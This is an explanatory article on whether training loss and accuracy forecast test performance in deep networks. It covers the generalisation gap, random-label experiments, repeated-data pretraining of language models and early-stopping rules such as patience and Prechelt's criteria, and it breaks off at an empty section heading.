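# Whether training loss and accuracy forecast test performance in deep networks

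## What training curves measure and what they are asked to predict

A training curve plots a neural network's loss or accuracy against the number of training steps or passes through the data. Loss is a numerical penalty for poor predictions, and accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz et al., 2026) describes loss and accuracy on the training data as the standard signals of progress. Practitioners use them to check that a model is learning properly, to decide when to stop training, and to forecast performance on test data. Forecasting is the most ambitious of these uses because it means predicting performance on new examples from performance on examples the network was trained on.

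### Loss, accuracy and the training step

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. For instance, it might take a photograph and compute a probability for each of the labels "cat" and "dog". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers, called the training set. The training loss is the average penalty for error over those examples.

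For classification the usual penalty is cross-entropy. When each example has exactly one right label, this comes down to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. Take two photographs of cats:

- The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, so the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105.
- The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, so the loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511.

The average penalty is 0.308. The penalty is zero only when the model gives the correct label all the probability, and it grows without limit as the correct label's probability approaches zero. The same penalty applies to language models, where the label is the next word or word fragment.

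Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, regardless of how confident the network was. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model with 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80%. Its error, the share of wrong predictions, is 20%. If the network rated "cat" the more likely label for both cat photographs above, its accuracy on that pair is 100%, although the loss is still 0.308. Accuracy can also be the wrong measure to use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a cancer test where 99% of the samples are healthy. A classifier that always answers "no cancer" is 99% accurate but finds no one who is ill.

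Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and a step moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The number ε is the learning rate. Hanada uses a Taylor expansion to show that, for a small enough ε, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by roughly ε times the squared length of the gradient. The procedure is designed to lower the training loss, so a falling loss shows that the optimisation is working. This is a much weaker finding than that the network has learned something useful beyond the training data.

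In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, since computing the gradient over the whole training set would be slow. One full pass through the training set is an epoch. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps. The loss on a batch depends partly on which examples it contains, so a curve with one point per step looks jagged even when training is going well.

Many training runs also include weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. The simplest version adds a penalty c × (sum of the squared weights) to the loss. The slope of that penalty for a single weight is 2c times the weight, so each gradient step with learning rate ε multiplies the weight by 1 − 2εc, in addition to making the usual update from the data. Weights that do little to reduce the loss therefore decay towards zero. Some software includes the penalty in the loss it plots and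 some does not, so curves from different sources may not be directly comparable.

The trainer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Any point on a training curve that has a checkpoint corresponds to a model that somebody could deploy.

### From seen to unseen examples

Overfitting is a closer fit to the training examples than to the source they came from. Hanada explains it with a training set of cats and dogs that contains a few white dogs but no white cats. A network can lower its training loss a little further by learning that white animals are dogs, but it will then misclassify white cats. Weight decay discourages this because the false rule helps with only a few pictures, and the resulting drop in loss may be smaller than the added penalty for larger weights.

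Researchers want to know the population loss, which is the expected loss on a new example from the data distribution, the real or idealised source of the examples. They cannot compute it exactly because they do not have the distribution itself. Instead, they estimate it with the held-out loss, which is the same average penalty computed on examples they set aside and never use to update the weights.

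The training loss has the same formula as the loss on held-out examples, but it is a poor estimate of the loss on new data. The network is fixed before it is tested on held-out examples, so measuring its error on them is like estimating any other average from a random sample. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that the training error is in general a biased estimate because the weights depend on the training examples. It is usually too low.

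For the held-out estimate there is even a simple guarantee. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives it from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities. With n held-out examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples and δ set at 5%, the guaranteed margin is 1.2 percentage points. The guarantee holds only if nobody used those examples to train or select the network, so it doesn't apply to the training set.

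Careful practitioners hold out two sets of data. They compare checkpoints or settings on the validation set during training, and each choice fits the outcome slightly to that set, so they use the test set only once, at the end, to report the result. But researchers reuse benchmark test sets for years, and Dive into Deep Learning says that the accuracies in its own experiments are validation accuracies, since it has no true test set.

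### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, or the same difference between losses. Rearranged, the definition reads:

test error = training error + generalisation gap

Test error equals training error plus the gap between the two. Hardt and Recht call the population version of this identity "tautological, yet important". It separates the part of the test error that a training curve shows from the part it leaves out. When training and validation error are both high and the gap between them is small, the model is underfitting, meaning it has not captured the pattern even in the data it has. A large gap usually indicates overfitting, but the gap matters only as part of the sum. A model with 1% training error and 8% test error is better than one with 12% and 13%, even though its gap is wider.

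Deep networks push the identity to an extreme. Many have so many weights that they can fit the training set exactly, driving the training error to zero, which researchers call interpolation. The identity then reduces to

test error = generalisation gap

and the training error has no further information to give. Hardt and Recht report a case with a network of about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 50,000 training examples in ten classes. They list four versions of the training procedure, with and without weight decay and with and without random cropping of the images. All four ended at 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy ranged from 85.75% to 89.31%, so the whole of each model's test error, between about 11% and 14%, was gap.

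Training loss can keep falling for many epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. An example counts as correct once the right label has the highest probability, but the network can still lower its cross-entropy by raising that probability, for example from 0.9 to 0.99.

### Three uses of a curve

The term "learning curve" refers to several kinds of plot. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) distinguishes curves that plot performance against the number of training examples from curves that plot it against training time on a fixed set of examples. It defines both in terms of performance on new data, averaged over random draws of the training set and over the algorithm's randomness. In practice, people usually plot a single run, often using only the training data.

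People use training curves to make three decisions. The first is which of the checkpoints saved so far in a run will perform best on new data. The second is whether to continue training, which depends on models that do not exist yet. The third is which runs to drop, which requires ranking runs that differ in, say, learning rate or network design. Mohr and van Rijn make a similar distinction between early stopping, which compares a run with its own future performance, and early discarding, which compares it with a competing run.

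The error identity shows that a signal can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Between two checkpoints of the same run, test error falls if and only if training error falls by more than the gap grows. If the gap stays roughly constant during a run, the checkpoint with the lowest training error is the right one to keep. But the gap may differ between runs. Suppose run A ends with 2% training error and a gap of 10 points, and run B ends with 4% and a gap of 6 points. Run A has lower training error, but its test error is 12%, compared with 10% for run B.

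Training error can rank runs correctly and still be a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. If two runs have the same gap between training and test error at every epoch, training error at epoch 80 ranks them correctly. But if that gap widens quickly after epoch 50, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest training error would keep epoch 80 of the better run, even though epoch 50 might have had lower test error.

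Deciding whether to continue training is harder, because even a perfect record of test error so far does not determine what the error will be after another week of training. Ranking runs early is difficult for the same reason, since two curves can cross and the run that leads after ten epochs can finish behind.

### Four premises

An engineer who is a fifth of the way through a run and sees the training loss falling steadily might conclude that the finished model will serve its users well. The conclusion may be right, but the engineer needs four premises to reach it from the curve alone.

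1. **The generalisation gap is small or changes predictably.** It fails if the network is memorising individual examples, so that the gap widens while the training loss goes on falling.
2. **The present trend will continue.** It fails if performance on new data changes direction late, as in epoch-wise double descent (test error that falls, rises and falls again) or grokking (test accuracy that rises long after training accuracy has become near perfect).
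3. **The loss tracks the metric of interest.** It fails if the loss moves because the network has become more or less confident, while the answers that people care about stay the same or get worse.
4. **The evaluation data come from the same distribution as the training data.** It fails if the model meets new kinds of users, equipment or subject matter once it is in service.

Different decisions depend on different premises. Choosing the best existing checkpoint by training loss requires no premise about future training, but it does require that any growth in the gap between training and test loss be smaller than the fall in training loss. Ranking finished runs by training loss requires that, for every pair of runs, the gaps differ by less than the training losses do.

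Plotting held-out loss beside training loss removes the need for the first premise, since the held-out curve measures the sum directly, up to sampling error. This is the main reason for keeping a validation set. The other three premises are still needed. A validation curve that has been falling for twenty epochs still has to be extrapolated, and a validation set split off at random from the training collection will be missing whatever that collection is missing.

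Extrapolation often takes the form of a fitted formula. According to Mohr and van Rijn, the most common by far is the inverse power law,

error at s = α + β × s^(−γ)

where s is the number of examples or the amount of training, and α, β and γ are positive numbers chosen to match the points observed so far. The error falls quickly at first, then ever more slowly towards the floor α. Such a curve can only go down. Whoever fits it has therefore assumed the second premise in advance, and a narrow error band around the fit offers no protection if the true curve has another shape. Mohr and van Rijn also pass on a warning that the formula which best fits the early points is not always the one that best predicts the later ones.

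The fourth premise underlies most of the theory as well. Dive into Deep Learning states it as the assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from identical distributions, and says that without it, or some weaker substitute, we can conclude nothing about performance on new data. Hardt and Recht end their chapter on generalisation by noting the same restriction, that the results relate performance on a sample to performance on the distribution that produced it. They add that large models which generalise well in this narrow sense can fail dramatically after small changes in the environment. The guarantee of 1.2 percentage points likewise holds only for new examples from the same source as the 10,000, and a deployed model may get its examples from somewhere else.

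## Training loss on fresh data and on repeated data

The first premise is that the gap between training and test performance is small or changes predictably. Its truth depends mainly on whether the network has already trained on an example when the software records the loss on that example. Most large language models make a single pass over their text, so almost every example is new. Image classifiers usually train on the same pictures dozens of times, and language-model developers have begun to repeat text too, because good text is running short.

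### One pass over the data

A step of single-pass training has a fixed order. The network makes predictions on a new batch, the software records the average loss, and only then does the optimiser use the batch to change the weights. Write θ for the weights before the update and z₁, …, z_b for the b examples in the batch. The point on the training curve is

batch loss = (1/b) × [loss(θ, z₁) + … + loss(θ, z_b)]

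The weights θ depend on the random starting point and on every earlier batch, but not on the current one. If the trainer draws examples independently from the data distribution, each example's expected loss, given θ, is the population loss of θ, and so is the expected average over the batch. The batch loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the population loss at that step, for the same reason that a held-out loss is. This argument no longer applies to the batch once the optimiser has used it.

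*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) states that the estimate is unbiased only because the weights and the new example are independent, which is no longer true after the first epoch. The paper also measured how single gradient steps on CIFAR-10 changed the training loss, the test loss, and the loss on the batch used for the step. The difference between the changes in training and test loss was too small to distinguish from noise, while the batch loss changed far more than either. Recording the batch loss after the update would therefore make the network look much better than it was.

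The training loss on a single batch can be noisy even when it is an unbiased estimate. A batch of 64 passages, each 2,048 tokens long (a token is a word or word fragment), contains 131,072 predictions but only 64 separately drawn texts. Averaging over many steps reduces the noise. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) smoothed the training loss over a window that grew with the step number, and found that the result matched the validation loss roughly to within the validation loss's sampling error of about 0.001 to 0.002. In runs like these, the gap between the two losses is close to zero, so the training curve is nearly as useful as a held-out curve.

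Several ordinary features of a training run can spoil this match. The most common is duplication. Even in a single pass over a corpus, the same passage may appear many times, and by the second appearance the weights already depend on it. If a tenth of each batch is text the network has seen, and the loss on that text is 0.5 lower than on new text, the recorded loss is 0.05 too low, which is at least 25 times the sampling error above. Copies of training text in the held-out set also make the held-out loss too low. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, guarded against this by removing every training window that exactly matched a test window.

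Smoothing can bias the measured loss in the opposite direction, making it too high. An average over the last 1,000 steps is close to the loss about 500 steps ago. If the loss is falling by 0.0001 per step, the average is 0.05 too high. Late in a run, when the loss might fall by only 0.000001 per step, the error is 0.0005, which is too small to notice.

Dropout also raises the training curve. It switches off randomly chosen units during training but not during evaluation, so the training loss is measured with part of the network missing. Randomly corrupting the training inputs has a similar effect if evaluation uses uncorrupted inputs. Either may be enough to explain a validation curve that runs below the training curve.

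A change in the data mixture is harder to spot. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.5 on prose and 1.5 on program code, which is more predictable. With 10% code in the mixture, the average loss is 2.4. If the trainer raises the share of code to 30% partway through, the average drops to 2.2, although the model has learned nothing. Each batch loss is still an unbiased estimate of the loss on the current mixture, but that mixture has changed. Plotting the loss for each source separately, or measuring it on a held-out set with a fixed composition, avoids this problem.

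### Why reuse biases the training loss

Linear regression shows exactly what goes wrong when a model is evaluated on the same data used to fit it. Suppose there are n observations with fixed inputs, and each label is a linear function of p input variables plus independent noise with mean zero and variance s². Least squares fits the p coefficients by minimizing the average squared error on these labels.

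Think of the noise in the n labels as a point in n-dimensional space, with expected squared length ns². Least squares can match any pattern of labels that lies within p of those dimensions, so it absorbs the part of the noise that falls there, which has expected squared length ps². The remaining (n − p)s² is the total squared error on the training labels. Per observation,

expected training error = s²(1 − p/n)

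Now draw fresh labels for the same inputs. The new noise is independent of the fit, so it contributes its full s² per observation. The old noise that the fit absorbed is still in the predictions, where it now counts as error and adds ps²/n:

expected error on fresh labels = s²(1 + p/n)

With 100 observations, 50 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the expected training error is 0.5 and the expected error on fresh labels is 1.5. The true function would have an expected error of 1 on fresh labels. The training error is half that because the model has partly fitted the noise in the training labels.

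The difference between the two errors is 2s²p/n, as *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) also gives it. Statisticians call it optimism, a name that *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) credits to Bradley Efron. For normally distributed noise there is a more general formula, which covers other fitting methods under mild conditions:

optimism = (2s²/n) × (sum over the observations of how much each prediction moves when its own label moves)

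For least squares, the sum is p. If the model fits every label exactly, each prediction moves one for one with its label, so the sum is n. The training error is then 0, and the expected error on fresh labels is 2s².

The expected error is even higher on fresh inputs. For normally distributed inputs, *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) derives an expected error of s²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), or about 2.02 in the example. Adding 40 irrelevant variables, for 90 coefficients in all, lowers the expected training error from 0.5 to 0.1 but raises the expected error on new inputs from 2.02 to 11, so choosing between the two models by training error would select the worse one.

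The gap also grows during training. If gradient descent fits the model from a fixed starting point, the weights are at first independent of the labels, so the optimism is zero. It then grows towards 2s²p/n as the fit converges. Each further pass over the data lowers the training error partly by fitting real structure and partly by fitting noise, and the training curve shows only the combined effect.

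In this simple case, training error can still be used to predict test error because the gap between them is predictable. If the noise variance is known, adding 2s²p/n to the training error gives an unbiased estimate of the error on fresh labels. There is no such correction for deep networks. If p were the number of weights, a network with 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training images would have a p/n of about 33, and the formula would imply a negative training error.

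### Random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how far the gap between training and test performance can move without any change to the network. Zhang and colleagues replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, with random ones. They then trained standard image classifiers with the same settings as before. The random labels stayed the same from epoch to epoch, so a network could memorise them, but they bore no relation to the pictures and could not help it classify new ones.

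These are the results without weight decay, dropout or random changes to the images:

| Network and data | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
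| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The small Inception network that Hardt and Recht discuss, which has 1.6 million weights, reached perfect training accuracy with random labels, just as it did with true ones, but learned nothing useful from the random labels. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the researchers had not even tuned the settings for the random labels.

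The training curves gave little indication of how poorly the networks would perform on test data. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling but then dropped quickly, and training took only a small constant factor longer overall. In further experiments on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks always reached zero training error, while test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the fraction approached one.

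The experiment undercut the standard explanations of why the gap is sometimes small. Statistical learning theory bounds the gap by the capacity of the model class, meaning the range of functions that the network can represent. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, measures how well those functions can match random labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Networks that fit random labels score about 1, so the resulting bound allows a gap of any size. Another approach, uniform stability, measures the most that the outcome can change when one training example is replaced. This measure does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish a network that generalises from one that has memorised noise.

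Regularisation, which is meant to limit overfitting, did not explain the difference either. Networks trained without it still did well on true labels. Inception V3 trained with both dropout and weight decay still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels.

The theorems remain true. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the theorems guarantee a small gap between training and test performance for any data distribution, provided the model class is simple enough. Deep networks do not meet this condition, but they can generalise well without the guarantee, perhaps because they suit the kind of data that people give them.

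Sterkenburg and colleagues also explain why no theorem could guarantee that the gap between training and test error shrinks to zero here. If 10% of the labels in the source are unpredictable errors, even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of new examples. A network with zero training error therefore has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however large its training set.

The random-label runs show that a network can reach perfect training accuracy whether it has learned a great deal or nothing that applies to new data, so you cannot tell which has happened from the final training accuracy alone. The runs do not show that networks also treat ordinary data as a list of arbitrary facts to memorise, and the test accuracy of networks trained on true labels rules that out.

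### Comparing a run with a twin on fresh data

Once training error reaches zero, splitting test error into training error and gap is no help. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, proposed another split. Imagine a twin of the run, with the same network design, the same settings and the same number of steps, except that every batch consists of new examples. Then

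test error = twin's test error + (test error − twin's test error)

The second term, called the bootstrap error, measures the harm done by reusing examples. It compares two networks on the same test data, whereas the ordinary generalisation gap compares one network's performance on training and test data. The first term depends only on how fast the network learns from an endless supply of fresh examples. Since the twin trains in a single pass, its training batches give an unbiased estimate of this term.

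The experiment needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so the researchers generated six million similar ones with an image-generating model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. The ordinary run trained on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs. The fresh-data run saw 5 million images once each, so it took the same number of steps but saw 100 times as many distinct images. The researchers stopped both runs when the ordinary run's training error reached 1%, if that happened before epoch 100. After that point, the ordinary run has little left to learn from, while the fresh-data run keeps improving.

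The ordinary run and its twin ended with very similar test performance across a range of standard designs and learning rates. Nakkiran and colleagues then sampled 500 random convolutional networks, a type suited to images, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million weights. The final results of each ordinary run and its twin were often within 3 percentage points of each other, even though the ordinary runs could have large gaps between training and test error.

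A convolutional network and a fully connected one both got close to zero training error on the 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on test images. Training error didn't reveal this difference, but training on fresh data did, because the convolutional network also learned much faster there. When training repeated the same images, having more of them helped mainly by delaying the point at which the network ran out of errors to learn from.

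The agreement was weaker with small training sets and without random changes to the images. It can fail badly in linear regression, as in one example with 1,000 dimensions and 20 observations, and it can fail when test error rises and falls again during training. It also does not extend to cross-entropy loss. As the network in the ordinary run becomes more confident, its test loss moves far from the twin's, even while its accuracy stays close.

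How closely the two runs agree also depends on the measure. The researchers compared soft error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the right label. Suppose that pictures of a certain kind are labeled "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" 10% of the time, and nothing in a picture shows which label it has. After enough fresh data, the twin gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It always answers "cat" and is wrong 10% of the time, but its soft error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. A network that has fitted the noisy training labels exactly tends to reproduce the noise. It answers "cat" for about 90% of new pictures and "dog" for the rest, with near certainty each time, so its error and its soft error are both 18%. The two runs therefore have the same soft error, although the ordinary run makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

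The framework is impractical for forecasting because anyone with enough fresh data to train the twin would use that data for the real run. It is useful for understanding the early part of a run on repeated data. For a while, training on an example a second or third time improves test performance almost as much as training on a new one, even though the training loss is already biased.

### Language models on repeated text

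The same pattern appears in language models. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and varied how many times they repeated the training text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one of the same size trained for a single pass over 178 billion. The study reports held-out loss throughout because heavy repetition can produce extreme overfitting.

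The researchers summarised their runs in a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth. With U distinct tokens and R repeats after the first pass,

effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

The constant 15 comes from a fit to their runs. Four epochs mean R = 3, which gives 3.7U, almost the full 4U. Sixteen epochs give 10.5U. No number of epochs gives more than 16U, so returns fade after about 16 passes. Under this formula, extra epochs can stop helping but never do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues did see the loss start to rise midway through some runs, including some with 44 epochs. They left this rise out of the formula and expected that suitable regularisation could prevent it.

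In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text for 100 epochs. Validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and rose over the remaining 84 epochs, eventually well above its level after the first epoch.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) plots training loss beside validation loss. For an 85-million-parameter model trained on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text, validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Training loss kept falling, so its direction did not show when validation loss began to rise.

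*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (Shin and Kim, 2026) shows how misleading the level of the training loss can be. The paper uses artificial text, generated by a random process in which each token depends only on the one before. This makes it possible to calculate the entropy rate, the lowest average loss that any model can reach on new text. In every run on repeated data, the training loss fell far below this limit, just as the training error of 0.5 in the regression example lies below the noise variance of 1. In a matching run with abundant data, the held-out loss rose by at most 0.004 after its minimum, so the large rise in held-out loss on repeated data came from the repetition and not from long training.

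The same study trained a larger model, with 336 million parameters, on ten small real corpora, including Korean and Japanese web pages, program code and chess games. The validation loss began to rise within eight epochs on all ten.

### What moves the turning point

Model size has the most consistent effect. With the corpus held at 100 million tokens, Yang and colleagues found that the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as the model grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters. With a corpus of one billion tokens, Chai and Xiong found that it fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. A larger model has more capacity to fit the peculiarities of a fixed corpus, and it does so sooner. An epoch count that worked for a small trial model may therefore be far too high for the full-sized one.

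The picture changes if the corpus grows along with the model. Chai and Xiong also gave each model 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, over sizes from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On web text the best number of epochs then stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. They summarise the cost of repetition, across most of their runs, with a single quantity:

z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / distinct tokens

Held-out loss after training on repeated text is higher than after an equally long run on fresh text by about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte. Bits per byte is cross-entropy on a base-2 scale, divided by the length of the text in bytes. At a common total training length of 20 tokens per parameter, four epochs mean five distinct tokens per parameter, so z = 3/5 = 0.6 and the penalty is about 0.01. With 16 epochs at the same total length, z is 12 and the penalty is about 0.29. The formula therefore agrees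 with the 2023 finding that four epochs barely raise the loss, and also accounts for the harm from more epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a one-epoch run for comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

The evidence on corpus size alone is less settled. If a larger model turns sooner on a fixed corpus, but not when the corpus grows in step, then a larger corpus by itself should delay the turn. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found just that for diffusion language models, which learn to restore missing words instead of predicting the next one. Their fitted rule, from more than 21,000 runs, is

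best number of epochs ∝ (distinct tokens)^0.39 / (parameters)^0.55

Yang and colleagues found the opposite. As their corpus grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 14 to 9.

Part of this disagreement comes from counting in epochs. An epoch on the larger corpus contains ten times as many steps, so the turn came after roughly 1,100 steps on 10 million tokens and roughly 6,900 on 100 million. The larger corpus supported a longer run, but less than ten times longer. The studies also used different methods. Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and found the minimum by comparing checkpoints within each run. Chai and Xiong trained a separate run for each number of epochs, with a learning rate that declined towards the end of that run, and they warn that intermediate checkpoints can rank options wrongly. Either difference might explain the rest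 of the conflict, but neither study isolates the cause, and no formula yet gives the turning point for a new corpus.

The training recipe matters at least as much. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that a few changes, including cutting the documents into new sequences at each epoch, moved the best checkpoint from epoch 20 to epoch 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from epoch 112 to epoch 240 for one with 153 million. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model that reached its lowest held-out loss at epoch 16 was almost the same size as the smaller of these. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones moved that minimum to epoch 28 and lowered it from 4.015 to 3.841.

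Random replacement also tests whether training loss could stand in for a held-out curve. On two of their artificial sources, Shin and Kim found that random replacement removed about 60% of the rise in held-out loss after the minimum. The model could still reproduce more of its training text word for word than without replacement, and its final training loss was about the same or lower, so training loss did not reflect the large difference in overfitting.

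A model can have a small gap between its training loss and its held-out loss and still predict new text poorly. Chai and Xiong compared two ways of repeating the same text the same number of times. One went through the whole corpus before starting again. The other repeated each portion many times in a row before moving on, so by the end of the run the model had not seen most of the text for a long while. This second order nearly closed the gap, but it raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The gap was small because the model did poorly on both the text it had trained on and new text, so an engineer who chose the run with the smaller gap would have picked the worse model. Stopping rules that use the held-out loss on a validation set avoid this error, although a low held-out loss does not establish how well the model will do on the tasks people want it for.

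## Rules for deciding when to stop training

Early stopping means ending a run, or keeping one of its earlier checkpoints, because a monitored signal has stopped improving. The signal is usually loss or accuracy on a validation set, so there is no need to assume that training performance reflects test performance. Every stopping rule still relies on the assumption that the present trend will continue. For example, someone who halts a run after ten epochs without progress assumes that more training would not produce a better checkpoint. Whether the loss tracks the metric of interest also matters when choosing between validation loss and validation accuracy as the signal.

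### Why stopping early can help

Linear regression shows how a shorter run can give a better model. Take two uncorrelated input variables with mean zero, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 0.01. Gradient descent starts with both coefficients at zero and minimises half the mean squared error. If v is the variance of an input and ε is the learning rate, then after t steps its coefficient has covered this share of the distance from zero to its least-squares value:

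share fitted = 1 − (1 − εv)^t

With ε = 0.1, 50 steps move the coefficient of the high-variance input 99.5% of the way to convergence and the coefficient of the low-variance input only 4.9%.

Stopping after 50 steps works well in this example. Suppose there are 100 observations, the noise variance is 1 and both true coefficients are 0.5. Fitting a coefficient fully adds 1/100 = 0.01 to the expected error, because it also fits some of the noise in the labels. Leaving it at zero instead adds v × 0.5², where v is the variance of its input. This is 0.25 for the high-variance input but only 0.0025 for the low-variance one. It is therefore best to fit the coefficient of the high-variance input and leave the other near zero, and 50 steps come close to doing so. The expected error above the noise floor is then about 0.012, compared with 0.020 at convergence, even though the training loss falls throughout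 training.

Weight decay has a similar effect. A penalty of strength c shrinks each coefficient to v/(v + 2c) of its least-squares value, where v is the variance of the input. With c = 0.1, that is 83% for the high-variance input and 4.8% for the low-variance one. This is why textbooks class early stopping as a form of regularisation. Early stopping helps only if what the model learns slowly adds little to its predictions. If the true coefficient of the low-variance input were 2, leaving it at zero would add 0.04 to the error, and stopping after 50 steps would make the predictions worse.

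### The patience rule

The most common stopping rule has one setting, the patience, which is the number of evaluations without improvement that the trainer will tolerate. It works as follows:

1. After each epoch, compute the validation loss.
2. If it is lower than every earlier value, save the checkpoint and set a counter to zero.
3. Otherwise, add one to the counter. A tie does not count as an improvement.
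4. When the counter reaches the patience, stop and return the saved checkpoint.

Here is an invented run with a patience of 3:

| Epoch | Validation loss | Counter | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | Save |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0 | Save |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | Save |
| 4 | 0.62 | 1 | Continue |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0 | Save |
| 6 | 0.59 | 1 | Continue |
| 7 | 0.61 | 2 | Continue |
| 8 | 0.60 | 3 | Stop, return epoch 5 |
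| 9 | 0.55 | – | Never reached |

The rule continues past the brief rise in loss at epoch 4, where a patience of 1 would have ended the run. It then stops at epoch 8, one epoch before the loss would have dropped to 0.55, and returns a checkpoint with a loss of 0.58. With a patience of 4, the run would have reached that improvement. If the loss only rose afterwards, the run would have ended at epoch 13 and returned the checkpoint from epoch 9.

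A longer patience gives some protection against temporary rises but adds epochs to the end of every run. No finite patience is always enough, and in epoch-wise double descent the rise before the second fall can last a long time. Patience is measured in evaluations, so a patience of 3 means 15 epochs if the software evaluates the model every five epochs.

### Prechelt's criteria

Lutz Prechelt's *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (1998), the classic comparison of stopping rules, shows a real validation error curve with 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The lowest point was at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 to find it took about seven times as long as stopping shortly after the first deep minimum at epoch 45, and lowered the validation error by 1.1%. Introductory texts of the time drew the curve as a smooth valley, which suggests stopping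 at the first rise.

Prechelt compared three families of rules. The simplest uses the generalisation loss, the percentage by which the current validation error exceeds the lowest one so far:

GL(t) = 100 × (validation error at t / lowest validation error up to t − 1)

Training stops once GL passes a threshold. In the invented run above, GL is 3.3 at epoch 4 and 5.2 at epoch 7, so training stops at epoch 4 with a threshold of 2 and at epoch 7 with a threshold of 5.

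Another family also uses the training curve. Prechelt reasoned that a rise in validation error is more likely to reverse while the training error is still falling quickly. He measured training progress over a strip of k epochs, with k = 5:

P(t) = 1000 × (average training error in the strip / lowest training error in the strip − 1)

Training stops when GL/P exceeds a threshold. Suppose GL is 5. If the training errors in the strip are 0.50, 0.48, 0.46, 0.44 and 0.42, P is about 95 and GL/P is about 0.05. If they are 0.202, 0.201, 0.201, 0.200 and 0.200, P is 4 and GL/P is 1.25. With a threshold of 1, training continues in the first case and stops in the second. Training error is a poor estimate of test error, but it is useful here because the rule uses it only to judge whether the network is still changing quickly.

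The third family stops training after the validation error has risen in s successive strips, however large or small the rises are. All three families return the checkpoint with the lowest validation error up to that point.

Prechelt tested 14 versions of these rules on 1,296 training runs, covering 12 problems with 214 to 7,200 examples each, and found no family of rules that was clearly the best. Switching from the fastest rule to one of the slowest lowered the test error by about 4% in relative terms (for example, from 10% to 9.6%) but made training take about four times as long. In about 60% of runs, the fastest rules matched the lowest validation error that any of the 14 reached, and the slowest did so in about 80%.

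These networks had at most a few dozen hidden units, so the 4% gain for a fourfold increase in training time is not a guide to present models. Prechelt's companion chapter, *Early Stopping*, reports that every generalisation-loss rule did badly on a problem about buildings. One version of that dataset was the only one in the study split by date instead of at random. Prechelt does not isolate the cause, but a split by date could easily violate the fourth premise, that the evaluation data resemble the training data.

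### Noise in the validation score

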